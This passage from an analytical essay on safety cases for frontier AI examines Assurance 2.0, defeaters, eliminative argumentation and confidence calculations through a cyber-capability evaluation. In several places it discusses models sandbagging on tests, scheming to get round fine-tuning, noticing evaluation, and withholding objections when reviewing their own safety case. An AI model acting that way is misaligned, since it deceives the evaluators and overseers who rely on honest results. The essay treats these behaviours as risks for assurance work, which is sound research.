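The measurements were accurate, but inferring survival from damage would have been a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend weighing evidence by how well it supports the useful claim. For a low score on hacking puzzles, the useful claim is that the model lacks the skill the puzzles represent.

An obvious measure is P(C|E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E. However, this may be high only because the reviewer already believed the claim. Confirmation measures compare it with the prior, P(C), which is the probability she gave the claim before seeing the evidence. Two of the simplest are named after John Maynard Keynes and Ellery Eells:

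- The Keynes measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities: log [P(C|E) / P(C)].

- The Eells measure is the difference between them: P(C|E) − P(C).

Both are zero if the evidence makes no difference, positive if it supports the claim and negative if it counts against it.

Take an invented example in which C is the claim that a model cannot find software weaknesses as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, and E is a score below the pass mark. If C is true, the model will almost certainly fail, so P(E|C) is 0.95. If C is false, there is still a 0.4 chance of a low score, because the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability or the model may have been sandbagging. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

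P(C|E) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.675 ≈ 0.70

The same test result has different effects for reviewers who start from different priors:

| Prior | Probability after the test | Eells | Keynes (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 0.06 |

The reviewer with a prior of 0.9 ends up most confident, but the test added very little to her confidence. If a safety case reported only the 0.955, a reader might credit the test for a belief that came from elsewhere, perhaps from the weakness of earlier models. In that case, the argument would depend mainly on the new model being like the old ones, and the author should state and support that claim.

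Reviewers also need to know whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. I. J. Good and Alan Turing measured this in their wartime codebreaking with log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]. In the example, the measure is log (0.95 / 0.4), or about 0.87, whatever the prior.

The developer should spend its effort on making sure that a capable model would pass the test. Suppose that better tools and extra training for the model reduced the chance of a misleadingly low score from 0.4 to 0.1. Starting from a prior of 0.5, the probability of the claim after the test would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. Raising P(E|C) from 0.95 to 0.99 instead would increase it only from 0.70 to 0.71.

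Bloomfield and Rushby encourage "what if" calculations like these, but in most cases do not advocate putting numbers on the evidence in an actual safety case. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough to expose a problem. Their example concerns a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a system has given the right output. The evidence that the oracle works is that testers validated it extensively on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, a good oracle and a bad one could both have performed well on the old version, so the evidence has no weight unless the developer can show that the changes do not matter. The same problem can arise when an AI developer reuses the grading software from its last model's evaluations.

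### Choosing a threshold and estimating the probabilities

A sound case needs evidence above a threshold, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not give a value for it. They suggest finding a suitable one through numerical experiments and advise against using it as a rigid criterion. Barrett and colleagues also found no procedure for obtaining the probabilities, and presume both omissions are deliberate because the right answer depends on the system and what could go wrong with it.

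That is reasonable for a general method, but it makes "sound" hard to interpret, because two developers could both call their cases sound after applying very different standards. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a case remains sound if a developer lowers the threshold and supplies weaker evidence to match, although confidence in its top claim should fall.

Even within one safety case, a single threshold can give odd results. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the Eells measure cannot exceed 0.1 for a claim with a prior of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.2, the imperfect test in the example would barely pass for a reviewer who starts at 0.5, while a perfect test would fail for one who starts at 0.9. The measures can also rank evidence differently. In the table, the Eells measure is highest for the prior of 0.5, and the Keynes measure is highest for 0.1. Bloomfield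 and Rushby know that rankings can differ, but expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong.

Good's measure avoids the difficulty with priors, but it depends heavily on P(E|not C), which may be the hardest number to estimate. A developer cannot count how often capable models get low scores without another way of knowing which models are capable. If two experts share a prior of 0.5, but one puts P(E|not C) at 0.2 and the other at 0.7, their probabilities for the claim after the test are 0.83 and 0.58.

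Bloomfield and Rushby are fairly optimistic about human judgement. They discuss a well-known experiment in which people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most then rate "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although the first cannot be more probable. Psychologists usually treat this as a mistake about probability. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the explanation that people are judging which statement the description supports more, which is what confirmation measures assess.

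Their other, less reassuring example is a test for a disease that affects 1% of a population. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but when people are asked to estimate that chance, their average answer is 85%. They may be right to sense that a positive result is strong evidence, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know the actual probability, just as a board deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely it is to be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that assessors will use Bayes' rule in cases like this. That requires a prior, and for a new frontier model there is no population of similar models from which to get one.

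### Whether safety arguments are inherently inductive

Safety engineers disagree about the requirement for deductive steps. Many existing safety cases contain inductive steps, in which the lower claims make the higher one likely without guaranteeing it. Some engineers think that any argument about real-world safety has to be inductive. Rushby himself used to describe safety arguments this way. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he calls an assurance case "an inductive argument" because it cannot provide unequivocal proof, and adds that there is no generally agreed way to assess such arguments.

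The later method is partly a way to avoid that difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive. To make the step deductive, the case's author has to identify what is missing and state it as a claim. They write that doubts "have nowhere to hide" in a deductive argument. The case as a whole is still uncertain, but the uncertainty is confined to the steps from evidence to claims, where reviewers can examine and weigh it.

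The 7-day example supports this reply, because a reader could easily have added 1, 5 and 1 without thinking about delays. But making a step deductive only moves the doubt elsewhere. One step in the cyber template is deductive only because of the claim that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to understate a model's ability. To support claims that a list is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that a competent team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. Frontier AI has no method with that kind of record. Even the most diligent team can miss something, so inferring from a careful search that the list is complete is as inductive as the step the claim was meant to repair.

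The reviewer is still better off, because she knows which claim to question, but she may not be able to answer the question. A case can be deductive in every step above the evidence and yet depend on one claim that nobody knows how to test.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow some inductive steps, but they want arguments to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". During drafting, an author can mark a gap with a placeholder claim that has no evidence below it. If a finished case still contains inductive steps or unsupported assumptions, evaluators should label it inductive. The cyber template would get this label because Goemans and colleagues assume their claim about effort and sandbagging without evidence.

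### Doubts that remain

A developer can keep such an exception only if the risk it leaves is small, and for frontier AI this can be very hard to show. Barrett and colleagues face this problem with the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within 1 day. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed. For their example, Barrett and colleagues assume that monitoring would eventually detect every attack and that only the timing is in doubt. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, they set this doubt aside when weighing the evidence and assess the risk of late detection separately.

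To assess that risk, experts would need to estimate how likely an attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day and how much harm it would do. But Goemans and colleagues proposed monitoring because nobody can evaluate unknown kinds of attack in advance, so the developer would have to estimate the risk from attacks it could not foresee. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this in Assurance 2.0. They mention the option of arguing that the systems under attack are resilient enough to cope, which would need its own evidence.

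Treating late detection as a minor doubt is also generous in this example, because the three deadlines use up all 7 days. If detection takes 2 days and the other steps take as long as they are allowed, the developer misses its target. Barrett and colleagues accept that if the doubt about monitoring is significant and the developer cannot reduce it, the case has failed to establish its top claim.

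## Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

The doubt about late detection is an example of a defeater. In Assurance 2.0, developers use defeaters to test an existing argument, whereas in eliminative argumentation they build the argument from defeaters.

### Three ways to attack an argument

The idea of a defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who wanted to know what an ideal reasoner should believe when new information conflicts with her earlier reasons. He wrote about the problem as early as 1967. In 1987 he distinguished defeaters that rebut a conclusion from those that undercut the reasoning behind it.

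In 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, applied Pollock's idea to safety arguments and added undermining defeaters, which attack evidence. They had begun to set out their approach a year earlier in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a report for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They explain the types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

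- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim. For instance, Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Tweety may really be a bat.
- An undercutting defeater describes a situation in which the evidence is right but the conclusion is still uncertain. Tweety may belong to a species that flies but be too young to do so.

Eliminative argumentation combines defeaters with an idea from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only if it eliminates a particular reason to doubt it.

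### Confidence maps and Baconian scores

Goodenough and colleagues draw the argument as a confidence map, which contains claims, evidence, defeaters and inference rules. An inference rule states how the evidence leads to the claim, much as a warrant does in Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to add premises until a step has no gaps, but in a confidence map the author accepts that the rule has exceptions and attaches these to the rule as undercutting defeaters.

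Their main example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs from trials show no user errors. The map contains six specific doubts about this evidence:

- The experts may have reviewed an out-of-date design (undermining).
- The review process may have been poor (undercutting).
- The logs may be inaccurate (undermining).
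- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity (undercutting).
- The users may have been atypical (undercutting).
- The conditions of use may have been atypical (undercutting).

In the example, the developers eliminate all but the last two of the six specific doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, which they read as "4 out of 6" and call a Baconian probability. They do not count the map's two broader doubts (that a review might find an ambiguity and that users might make errors because of one) because the six specific doubts replace them.

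A Baconian probability of 4|6 means that the developers have eliminated four of the six doubts on their list. It can't be reduced like a fraction, because 4|6 leaves two doubts and 2|3 leaves only one. The score has little or nothing to do with the chance that the claim is true. A score of 0|6 means no confidence and 6|6 means total confidence, but only in the sense that the developers have eliminated every doubt they listed.

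Each answer to a doubt can prompt another doubt. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. In the keypad example, they stop at the claim that the reviewers followed accepted practice for design reviews, which seems sensible in a field that has an accepted practice. In frontier AI, a claim that the evaluators followed accepted practice for drawing out a model's full ability would remove much less doubt, because there is no comparable consensus on how to do it.

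### A failed test suite as an eliminative argument

The earlier example with 40 hacking puzzles has the same form as the keypad logs, because in both cases people looked for a bad result and did not find one. The model solved 9 puzzles when the pass mark was 14. The developer concludes that the model cannot find software weaknesses as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The inference rule is "if the model scores below the pass mark, it lacks the ability". Here is one invented defeater of each type:

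| Type | Reason for doubt | What would eliminate it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The model may already have found weaknesses at this level outside the test | A search of the developer's internal logs that turns up no such case | Eliminated |
| Undermining | The test report may describe an earlier version of the model | A check that the tested weights match the released weights | Eliminated |
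| Undercutting | The evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability | A second round, with better tools and extra training, in which the model still scores below the pass mark, plus evidence that it was not sandbagging | Open |

The score is 2|3. Matching two sets of weights is a mechanical check, so the developer doesn't need to support it further. Searching the logs is less conclusive, because the developer's staff may never have asked the model to look for weaknesses. A reviewer could reasonably consider the doubt that search addresses still open and score the claim 1|3.

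### How an open doubt affects an Assurance 2.0 case

Assurance 2.0 assesses every claim as true, false or unsupported, with no partial credit for the doubts its author has eliminated (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*). When someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim above it become unsupported, even if the defeater is as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". In the example, the open doubt about the evaluators would leave the developer's top claim about cyber risk unsupported, however good the rest of the case was.

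The developer can restore support for the claim in several ways. It can refute the defeater, perhaps by running the second round of tests, and the case then stands as if nobody had raised the doubt. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to repair the argument, the system or both. For example, it might stop claiming that the model is incapable and argue instead that monitoring would catch any misuse. If the risk is small enough, the developer can accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

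One way to refute a defeater is to attach another defeater to it, but the second must introduce a new reason. If a reviewer suggests that the model was sandbagging, simply denying it does not advance the argument. The developer would do better to challenge a specific part of the reviewer's case, such as a claim that the model could tell when it was being tested.

When a claim in an assurance case turns out to be false, the claims it supports lose that support but may still be true. Suppose the model solves 20 of the 40 puzzles in the second round. The claim that it cannot reach the pass mark is now false. But the claim that it cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure is only unsupported, because the puzzles may be easier than real attacks. Inferring "if the model passes the puzzles, it is dangerous" from "if the model fails the puzzles, it is harmless" is the fallacy of denying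 the antecedent.

Most defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are exploratory, meaning they cast doubt on part of the case without necessarily contradicting it. They are not part of the main argument, but once the developer refutes them, they can stay in the case as commentary for later reviewers. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about whether evaluators should see this commentary. One of their colleagues thinks an assurance argument should be "a brief, not a debate", but evaluators may have doubts of their own and want to check that the developer has considered them.

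An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, and it forms a step in the main argument. Refuting the defeater therefore establishes the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use exact defeaters to fit eliminative argumentation into Assurance 2.0. In their example, the claim is that a newly installed light is OK, and the exact defeater is "the light is faulty". The assurance case's author then tries to refute every reason why the light might be faulty.

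Refuting every fault on the list shows that the light is OK only if the list is complete. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues give, a claim supported by a list of alternatives is true if any one of them is true, and is otherwise unsupported. Refuting every fault therefore makes "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, so the claim that the light is OK remains unsupported too. They recognise that "false" can legitimately be passed upwards when the lower claims are equivalent to the higher one. Their software does not do this because it does not interpret what the claims mean, so a person has to judge whether the list is complete.

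### Doubts that a developer accepts

Barrett and colleagues summarise three types of residual doubt that Bloomfield and Rushby identified:

- Deductiveness doubts are about whether a step in the reasoning is logically complete. One example is the cyber template's untested assumption about effort and sandbagging.
- Evidential doubts are mainly small weaknesses that affect many pieces of evidence at once, such as a minor flaw in the grading software used for every test.
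- Interior doubts concern steps that are logically valid but not sound in the context of use. The 7-day shutdown argument would be an example if its warrant turned out to be false in practice.

Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubts, which come from outside the case and are beyond the developer's control. For example, attackers might get better tools after the model's release. They relate these doubts to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely. They suggest managing some of these doubts by monitoring the system in use.

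The new category overlaps with the other three, because a change in the world matters to a safety case only if it makes some claim, warrant or piece of evidence in the case unreliable. The category is still useful because it helps the developer notice doubts that testing before release cannot remove.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an accepted residual doubt counts as false. Accepting a doubt therefore has the same effect on the claims above it as refuting it, and the top claim can be true again. Because the top claim's status does not show whether the developer refuted the doubts or accepted them, a reviewer should ask for a list of the accepted ones.

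### The cyber template's own defeaters

Goemans and colleagues included eight defeaters in their cyber template. In Barrett and colleagues' summary, they are:

- Cyber risks may develop faster than monitoring can keep up with.
- Developers have incentives not to shut a model down.
- Serious attacks may stay undisclosed.
- Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks.
- Aggregated scores may miss real capabilities.
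- The developer may have limited visibility of enhancements to the model.
- Attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation.
- The model may scheme and get round fine-tuning.

The defeater about aggregated scores shows how an accurate result can mislead. Suppose the test contained only 9 puzzles about industrial control software, and the model solved those 9 and no others. Its overall score of 22.5% would be correct, but it would have solved every puzzle about the software that matters most for an attack on a power grid. The developer could check for this by reporting scores by puzzle type. Most of the other defeaters, such as the developer's own incentives not to shut the model down, are harder for it to address.

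The template contains hints about how to mitigate many of these defeaters but leaves all eight open. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, its top claim is therefore unsupported, and its Baconian score would be 0|8. A template can't be faulted for this, because it isn't written for a particular model. Barrett and colleagues expect further work to eliminate or mitigate most of the defeaters, and they try to estimate how likely each one is to be justified.

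None of the eight describes an actual instance of a model helping an attacker, and a template could hardly include one. But a reviewer of a real safety case should look for such instances early, because one convincing counterexample can refute a claim that a model is incapable, whereas an undercutting defeater only leaves the claim uncertain.

### Whether eliminating a doubt raises confidence

Suppose a reviewer learns that the evaluators may not have drawn out a model's full ability, and the developer then proves that they did. She might end up more confident in the safety case than she was at the start, or only as confident.

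In eliminative argumentation, refuting a defeater should raise an assessor's confidence. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as "absence of doubt", which increases as doubts are eliminated. On this view, there is no earlier confidence to restore, because a test result has no meaning until someone has worked out which doubts it removes. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, refuting a defeater returns the affected claim to its previous status. Barrett and colleagues treat the choice between these views as open.

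The answer seems to depend on what the reviewer had already allowed for. Using the figures from the earlier calculation, suppose two reviewers both give the developer's claim a prior probability of 0.5. The first suspects from the outset that the evaluators were careless, so she gives a capable model a 0.4 chance of a low score. After the test, she gives the claim a probability of 0.70. The second assumes the evaluators were thorough, puts the chance of a misleading score at 0.1, and arrives at 0.90.

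When someone raises the doubt about the evaluators, the second reviewer's probability falls to 0.70, while the first reviewer's stays the same. The developer then eliminates the doubt by showing that the evaluators were thorough, which raises the first reviewer's probability to 0.90 and restores the second's to the same value.

A reviewer who puts the burden of proof on the developer should be more like the first, which favours the eliminative view. But eliminating a doubt does not always justify more confidence. If the developer refutes an objection that no sensible reviewer would have taken seriously, the reviewer's confidence should not change.

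### Whether the number of doubts means anything

A Baconian score gives every doubt the same weight. In the example of the failed test suite, the developer scored 2|3 because it had not eliminated the doubt about the evaluators. If it had eliminated that doubt but forgotten to check the model's version, the score would also be 2|3. Yet the developer could probably check the version in minutes, while a second round of tests might take weeks and reveal that the model is dangerous.

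The score also depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. If a reviewer split the doubt about the evaluators into three (poor tools, too little extra training and sandbagging), the score would fall from 2|3 to 2|5, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. If a developer lists no doubts, the score is 0|0, which fits the definitions of both no confidence and total confidence.

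Goodenough and colleagues reply that the total is "not so interesting". They care mainly about the remaining doubts, because these explain why confidence is incomplete and help the developer decide where more work is worthwhile. They were also exploring better ways to summarise a confidence map.

They have a separate answer to the objection that the list has no natural end. They concede that most people find this disturbing at first, but point out that every safety case may need revision when new information appears. Every team eventually decides that it has dealt with enough doubts, and a confidence map makes that decision explicit so that others can review it.

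These are good answers, but the first does little to defend the score. A reviewer can learn from a list of remaining doubts that the developer has not ruled out sandbagging, but she learns almost nothing from "2|3" alone. The second answer is most convincing in fields where past failures show which doubts tend to matter. A keypad designer, for example, can study how people have misread other keypads. A frontier AI developer has a much shorter record to study, so it is more likely to stop looking for doubts before anyone has thought of the most important one.

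### Searching for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues worry that a developer's stake in the conclusion will distort its reasoning, for example by leading it to choose proxy tasks on which the model is unlikely to do well. They therefore recommend giving other people the job of attacking the case, in three rounds:

1. The team that writes the case holds regular sessions to look for weaknesses. One technique is the pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason would be.
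2. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who did not help to write the case, look for further defeaters.
3. Outside reviewers, such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

The team revises the safety case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. They also cite an external review of a missile defence system, in which the reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, as they had no strong bias towards confirming the system was safe.

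One such success does not show how often outside reviewers find serious problems. The comparison with a trial also overstates the power of outside review. A prosecutor can compel witnesses to give evidence, but an outside reviewer may see only what the developer chooses to share, in which case the two sides' biases will not cancel out.

Eliminative argumentation changes the incentives within the team. The software company BlackBerry QNX asks the engineer who prepares an assurance case to argue that the system is unsafe. According to the company's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, this uses her confirmation bias to find faults and has exposed problems in arguments drawn in GSN. The evidence is the company's account of its own practice, without a controlled comparison. An engineer told to find faults may also hold back if her employer wants to release the product soon.

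Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist for cyber inability arguments, covering fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incomplete analysis and cognitive biases. Some of its questions should help a reviewer find specific mistakes. One is whether a key term is used consistently, because "uplift" might have a stricter meaning near the top of the case than further down. The checklist also covers circular arguments, such as citing an evaluation whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. Other questions are too broad to be of much use, because a developer can say it has mitigated "potential Black Swan Events" without giving a reviewer any evidence.

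Language models can also suggest defeaters, and Barrett and colleagues recommend using them as an aid in the first round. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites two projects from 2024 in which language models suggested defeaters and people checked the results. Some of the same researchers developed one of these, CoDefeater. In the other, Viger, Murphy and colleagues generated defeaters for eliminative arguments. More recent work has considered whether language models can review whole safety cases. Gohar and colleagues caution that the models' training biases can affect the results, so they want developers to disclose which tools they used.

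A tool that generates hundreds of objections would be a problem in Assurance 2.0, because the top claim stays unsupported until someone has dealt with all of them. Barrett and colleagues propose prioritising defeaters by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would affect the case and how much effort it would take to resolve. Another problem arises if a developer asks a model to criticise a safety case about itself, because a model that would deliberately fail a hacking test might also withhold its best objections.

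### Recording defeaters and inflating confidence

Someone who reviews a safety case months later needs to know why the team dismissed a doubt. Gohar and colleagues found that developers record defeaters inconsistently, and designed a standard form, the Defeater Card, to fix this. Besides basic details such as the date and status, it has six parts:

- What: the part of the case under attack, a description of the defeater and how somebody found it.
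- Why: the reasons for taking it seriously, the assumptions behind it and its severity.
- Who: the expertise of the people who examined it, and any automated tools they used.
- When: what triggers the problem, how often, and at what stage in the system's life.
- Where: the component and operating conditions it affects.
- How: the monitoring or mitigation, its reliability and limitations, and any remaining risk.

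Gohar and colleagues based the form on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases. They demonstrated it on a drone and on a molecular program that uses DNA strands to carry out logical operations. They also published 12 more cards covering seven safety-critical systems. These examples show that people who know the method well can fill in the cards for very different systems. They leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cards help reviewers reach better judgements.

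The drone in the example combines data from radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft, and its safety case assumes that using several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, however, combining the data can amplify errors if the sensors are badly calibrated. The card lists partial occlusion and radar clutter as examples of when the sensors may disagree, but the main mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would do nothing about radar clutter. The card makes this mismatch easy to spot, but a reviewer who only checked that every field was filled in would miss it.

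Gohar and colleagues warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a safety case look more rigorous than it is. They call it "defeater hacking" to leave out, misclassify or selectively include defeaters so that a case appears falsely robust. A team might focus on minor issues and overlook systemic ones, turning the search for defeaters into a compliance exercise. They also found defeaters in the literature that were too vague to be useful, amounting to "unless it doesn't work".

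Suppose the developer in the example of the failed test suite adds ten trivial doubts, such as whether the report has the right date, and eliminates them all, raising its score from 2|3 to 12|13. The higher score will not sway a reviewer who follows the advice of Goodenough and colleagues, because she will look at the one doubt that remains. Adding trivial doubts would not help in Assurance 2.0 either, because the top claim would still be unsupported.

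Neither method protects her if the developer leaves the serious doubt off the list. The score would then be 12|12, and in Assurance 2.0 nothing would stop the top claim from counting as true. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automated searches of logs and past failures, and third-party assessment. Third-party assessment seems the most promising, because a developer that wants to avoid a doubt can also interpret the criteria to suit itself or choose which logs to search.

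## Calculating confidence in the top claim

A safety case is either sound or not, so one that only just passes gets the same label as one that passes easily. A board deciding whether to release a model may want to know which kind it has. Assurance 2.0 therefore has an optional further step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call probabilistic valuation. Experts give a probability to each warrant and to each claim that rests directly on evidence. Simple arithmetic then combines these numbers up the chart to give a figure for the top claim.

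The calculation gives a level of confidence in the top claim, which is different from a probability stated in the claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers who want to argue for a particular failure rate to state that rate in the top claim and support it like any other claim.

### Two rules for a claim that needs all its parts

Suppose a claim C has a warrant W and sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ. In a sound case, these parts together entail C, so Bloomfield and Rushby identify confidence in C with the probability that all the parts are true:

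P(C) = P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ)

Strictly, this is a minimum, because C could be true even if one of the parts were false. For example, a developer might still take a model offline within 7 days after monitoring missed its deadline. But the argument gives a reviewer no reason to count on that.

The first rule is the product. If the parts are independent, so that learning whether one is true does not change the probability of the others, their probabilities multiply:

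P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The second rule adds up doubts. The doubt about a part is 1 minus the confidence in it, and the argument fails if at least one part is false. With one sub-claim and a warrant, the probability of failure is

P(S false) + P(W false) − P(both false)

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only overstate the doubt. The same reasoning extends to any number of parts and gives a lower bound:

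P(C) ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

Barrett and colleagues list independence among this rule's assumptions and, in deriving it, mistakenly write that the total doubt equals the sum of the individual doubts if they are independent. If two independent parts each carry a doubt of 0.1, the chance that both are false is 0.01, so the total doubt is 0.19, not 0.20. The sum is exact when no two parts can be false together. The lower bound holds however the parts depend on one another.

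Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer's monitoring, safety case revisions and shutdown procedure may all depend on the same budget and people. This gives a reviewer good reason to distrust the product of the confidence values, but it does not affect the lower bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the probabilities of a sub-claim (S) and its warrant (W) can be multiplied even when the two are not independent. The probability that both are true always equals P(W) multiplied by the probability of S given W, and they think an expert who assesses S within a sound case already assumes that W is true. This works if the expert does reason that way, so whoever collects the estimates should ask. With several sub-claims, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the product may be wrong. In their example, a computer has to keep its tasks separate in both time and memory, and the core of the operating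 system enforces both, so a single flaw there could defeat two sub-claims.

They also expect any good estimate to lie between the two results. That seems wrong when parts tend to fail together, for example because one careless team could spoil several of them. The chance that every part holds can then be higher than the product, up to the confidence in the weakest part.

### The numbers for the 7-day claim

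Barrett and colleagues apply both rules to their claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within 7 days. For illustration, they assign 0.6 to the sub-claim about monitoring, 0.9 to the one about revising the safety case and 0.8 to the one about the shutdown. On these values alone:

- The product is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43.
- The lower bound is 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30.

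Without knowing how the three sub-claims depend on one another, a reviewer can say only that the probability of all three being true is between 0.30 and 0.60.

The argument also has four warrants, one for each piece of evidence and one stating that the three activities follow each other without delay. When Barrett and colleagues include their doubts about these warrants, the product falls to 0.2. The doubts now add up to more than 1, which makes the lower bound negative, so Barrett and colleagues round it up to 0.

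Four warrants at about 0.82 each would reduce the product from 0.43 to 0.2, so none of them has to be very doubtful to have this effect.

The lower bound of 0 gives the reviewer no information about the 7-day claim, because every claim has a probability of at least 0. It doesn't support a confidence of 0 in the claim, which is what Barrett and colleagues say it suggests.

They then work backwards from a target of 95% confidence, giving all seven parts the same value, p. Under the lower bound, 7p − 6 has to equal 0.95, so p is about 99.29%. Under the product, p⁷ has to equal 0.95, so p is about 99.27%. The same calculation for larger arguments gives the following results:

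| Parts that need a number | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Lower bound if each part is at 99% | Product if each part is at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | 93% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 50% | 61% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 0% | 13% |

The two rules give nearly the same result when the total doubt is small, because two unlikely failures rarely happen together. The results differ more as the doubts add up.

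An expert who justifiably claims 99.3% confidence should be wrong about once in 140 such judgements, and one who claims 99.9% should be wrong about once in 1,000. Nobody has a record of that many predictions about whether executives would switch off a profitable AI model within a day. Fifty parts is also a small number, since the 7-day claim is only a piece of one branch of the cyber case. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, mentions a real assurance case with about 500 elements, although not all of these would need their own number.

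### Why a more detailed case scores lower

Under both rules, confidence in the top claim depends only on the numbers at the bottom of the chart. Rearranging the claims in between makes no difference, but adding another uncertain part always lowers the result. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a claim has three sub-claims and a warrant, each at 0.99, which gives a product of 0.96. If four such claims support another claim of the same kind, confidence in that claim is 0.85. Two more levels lower it to 0.52 and then 0.07, although the experts are 99% sure of each of the 256 parts at the bottom.

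An author can therefore raise the score by leaving out assumptions. Deleting the four warrants from the 7-day argument raises the product from 0.2 to 0.43 without making a shutdown any more likely. If two developers ran the same tests, the one that wrote out its assumptions more fully would get the lower score.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the other numbers should change when an author adds detail. For example, at the less demanding Level D of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the developer argues directly from the code to the high-level requirements. Levels A to C add low-level requirements in between, which requires more evidence but makes each step smaller and easier to verify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert assigns a confidence of 0.80 to the single large step and 0.95 to each of two smaller steps. The product of the two smaller steps is about 0.90, so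 the added detail has raised confidence.

But if the expert gives each smaller step only 0.88, the product is 0.77, so the added detail has lowered the calculated confidence. Dividing a claim raises the result only if the parts are much easier to support. Software engineers have good methods for checking code against low-level requirements, but dividing a claim about how executives will behave in a crisis into several smaller claims may not make any of them easier to check.

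Assurance 2.0 also lets an assessor correct the result by hand, using a factor f:

P(C) = f × P(all the parts are true)

An assessor can set f above 1 to reward a step with a strong justification, or below 1 to allow for residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give no formula for choosing f. Raising the 7-day claim from 0.2 to 0.95 would take a factor of 4.75, and a correction that large makes the final number little more than the assessor's own opinion. No factor can raise a lower bound of 0, so the assessor would have to overwrite that bound. Barrett and colleagues call these adjustments ad hoc and subjective. They suggest limiting the size of adjustments, or at least requiring the assessor to justify them.

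Bloomfield and Rushby also give two reasons why modern aircraft are so safe when calculations like these would give them low scores. First, an aircraft's control system reads its sensors and adjusts its outputs many times a second, so it usually corrects the effect of a small fault within a few cycles. Aircraft also have a lot of redundant equipment that can mask faults. Second, years of safe flight justify more confidence than anyone could have had beforehand. Neither reason applies easily to frontier AI. If a model gives an attacker working instructions for breaking into a power station, its next answer does not undo the harm, and each new model begins with no operating record.

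### From confidence to a failure rate

A number for confidence would be more useful if it helped a board estimate how often the system will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two by assuming that a system without a critical fault never suffers a critical failure. The probability of a failure on any one occasion is then

P(failure) = P(failure if there is a fault) × (1 − confidence that there is no fault)

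Suppose a safety case justifies 90% confidence that a system has no critical fault, and testing shows that a faulty system would fail at most once in 100 uses. The probability of failure is then at most 1 in 1,000. Without the safety case, the developer would need far more tests to show the same figure.

The 90% also puts a lower limit on the chance that the system never fails. That may be enough for one type of aircraft, but a regulator that approved ten types on this basis should expect one to have a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with this by adding evidence from a period of use without failures. Their method needs at least 90% confidence to start with, and they acknowledge that this may be hard to reach with the propagation rules.

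A year without known incidents is weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than a year without crashes is for an aircraft. An aircraft crash is hard to miss, but the victims of a cyberattack may never disclose it or learn that the attacker used AI.

### Where the starting numbers come from

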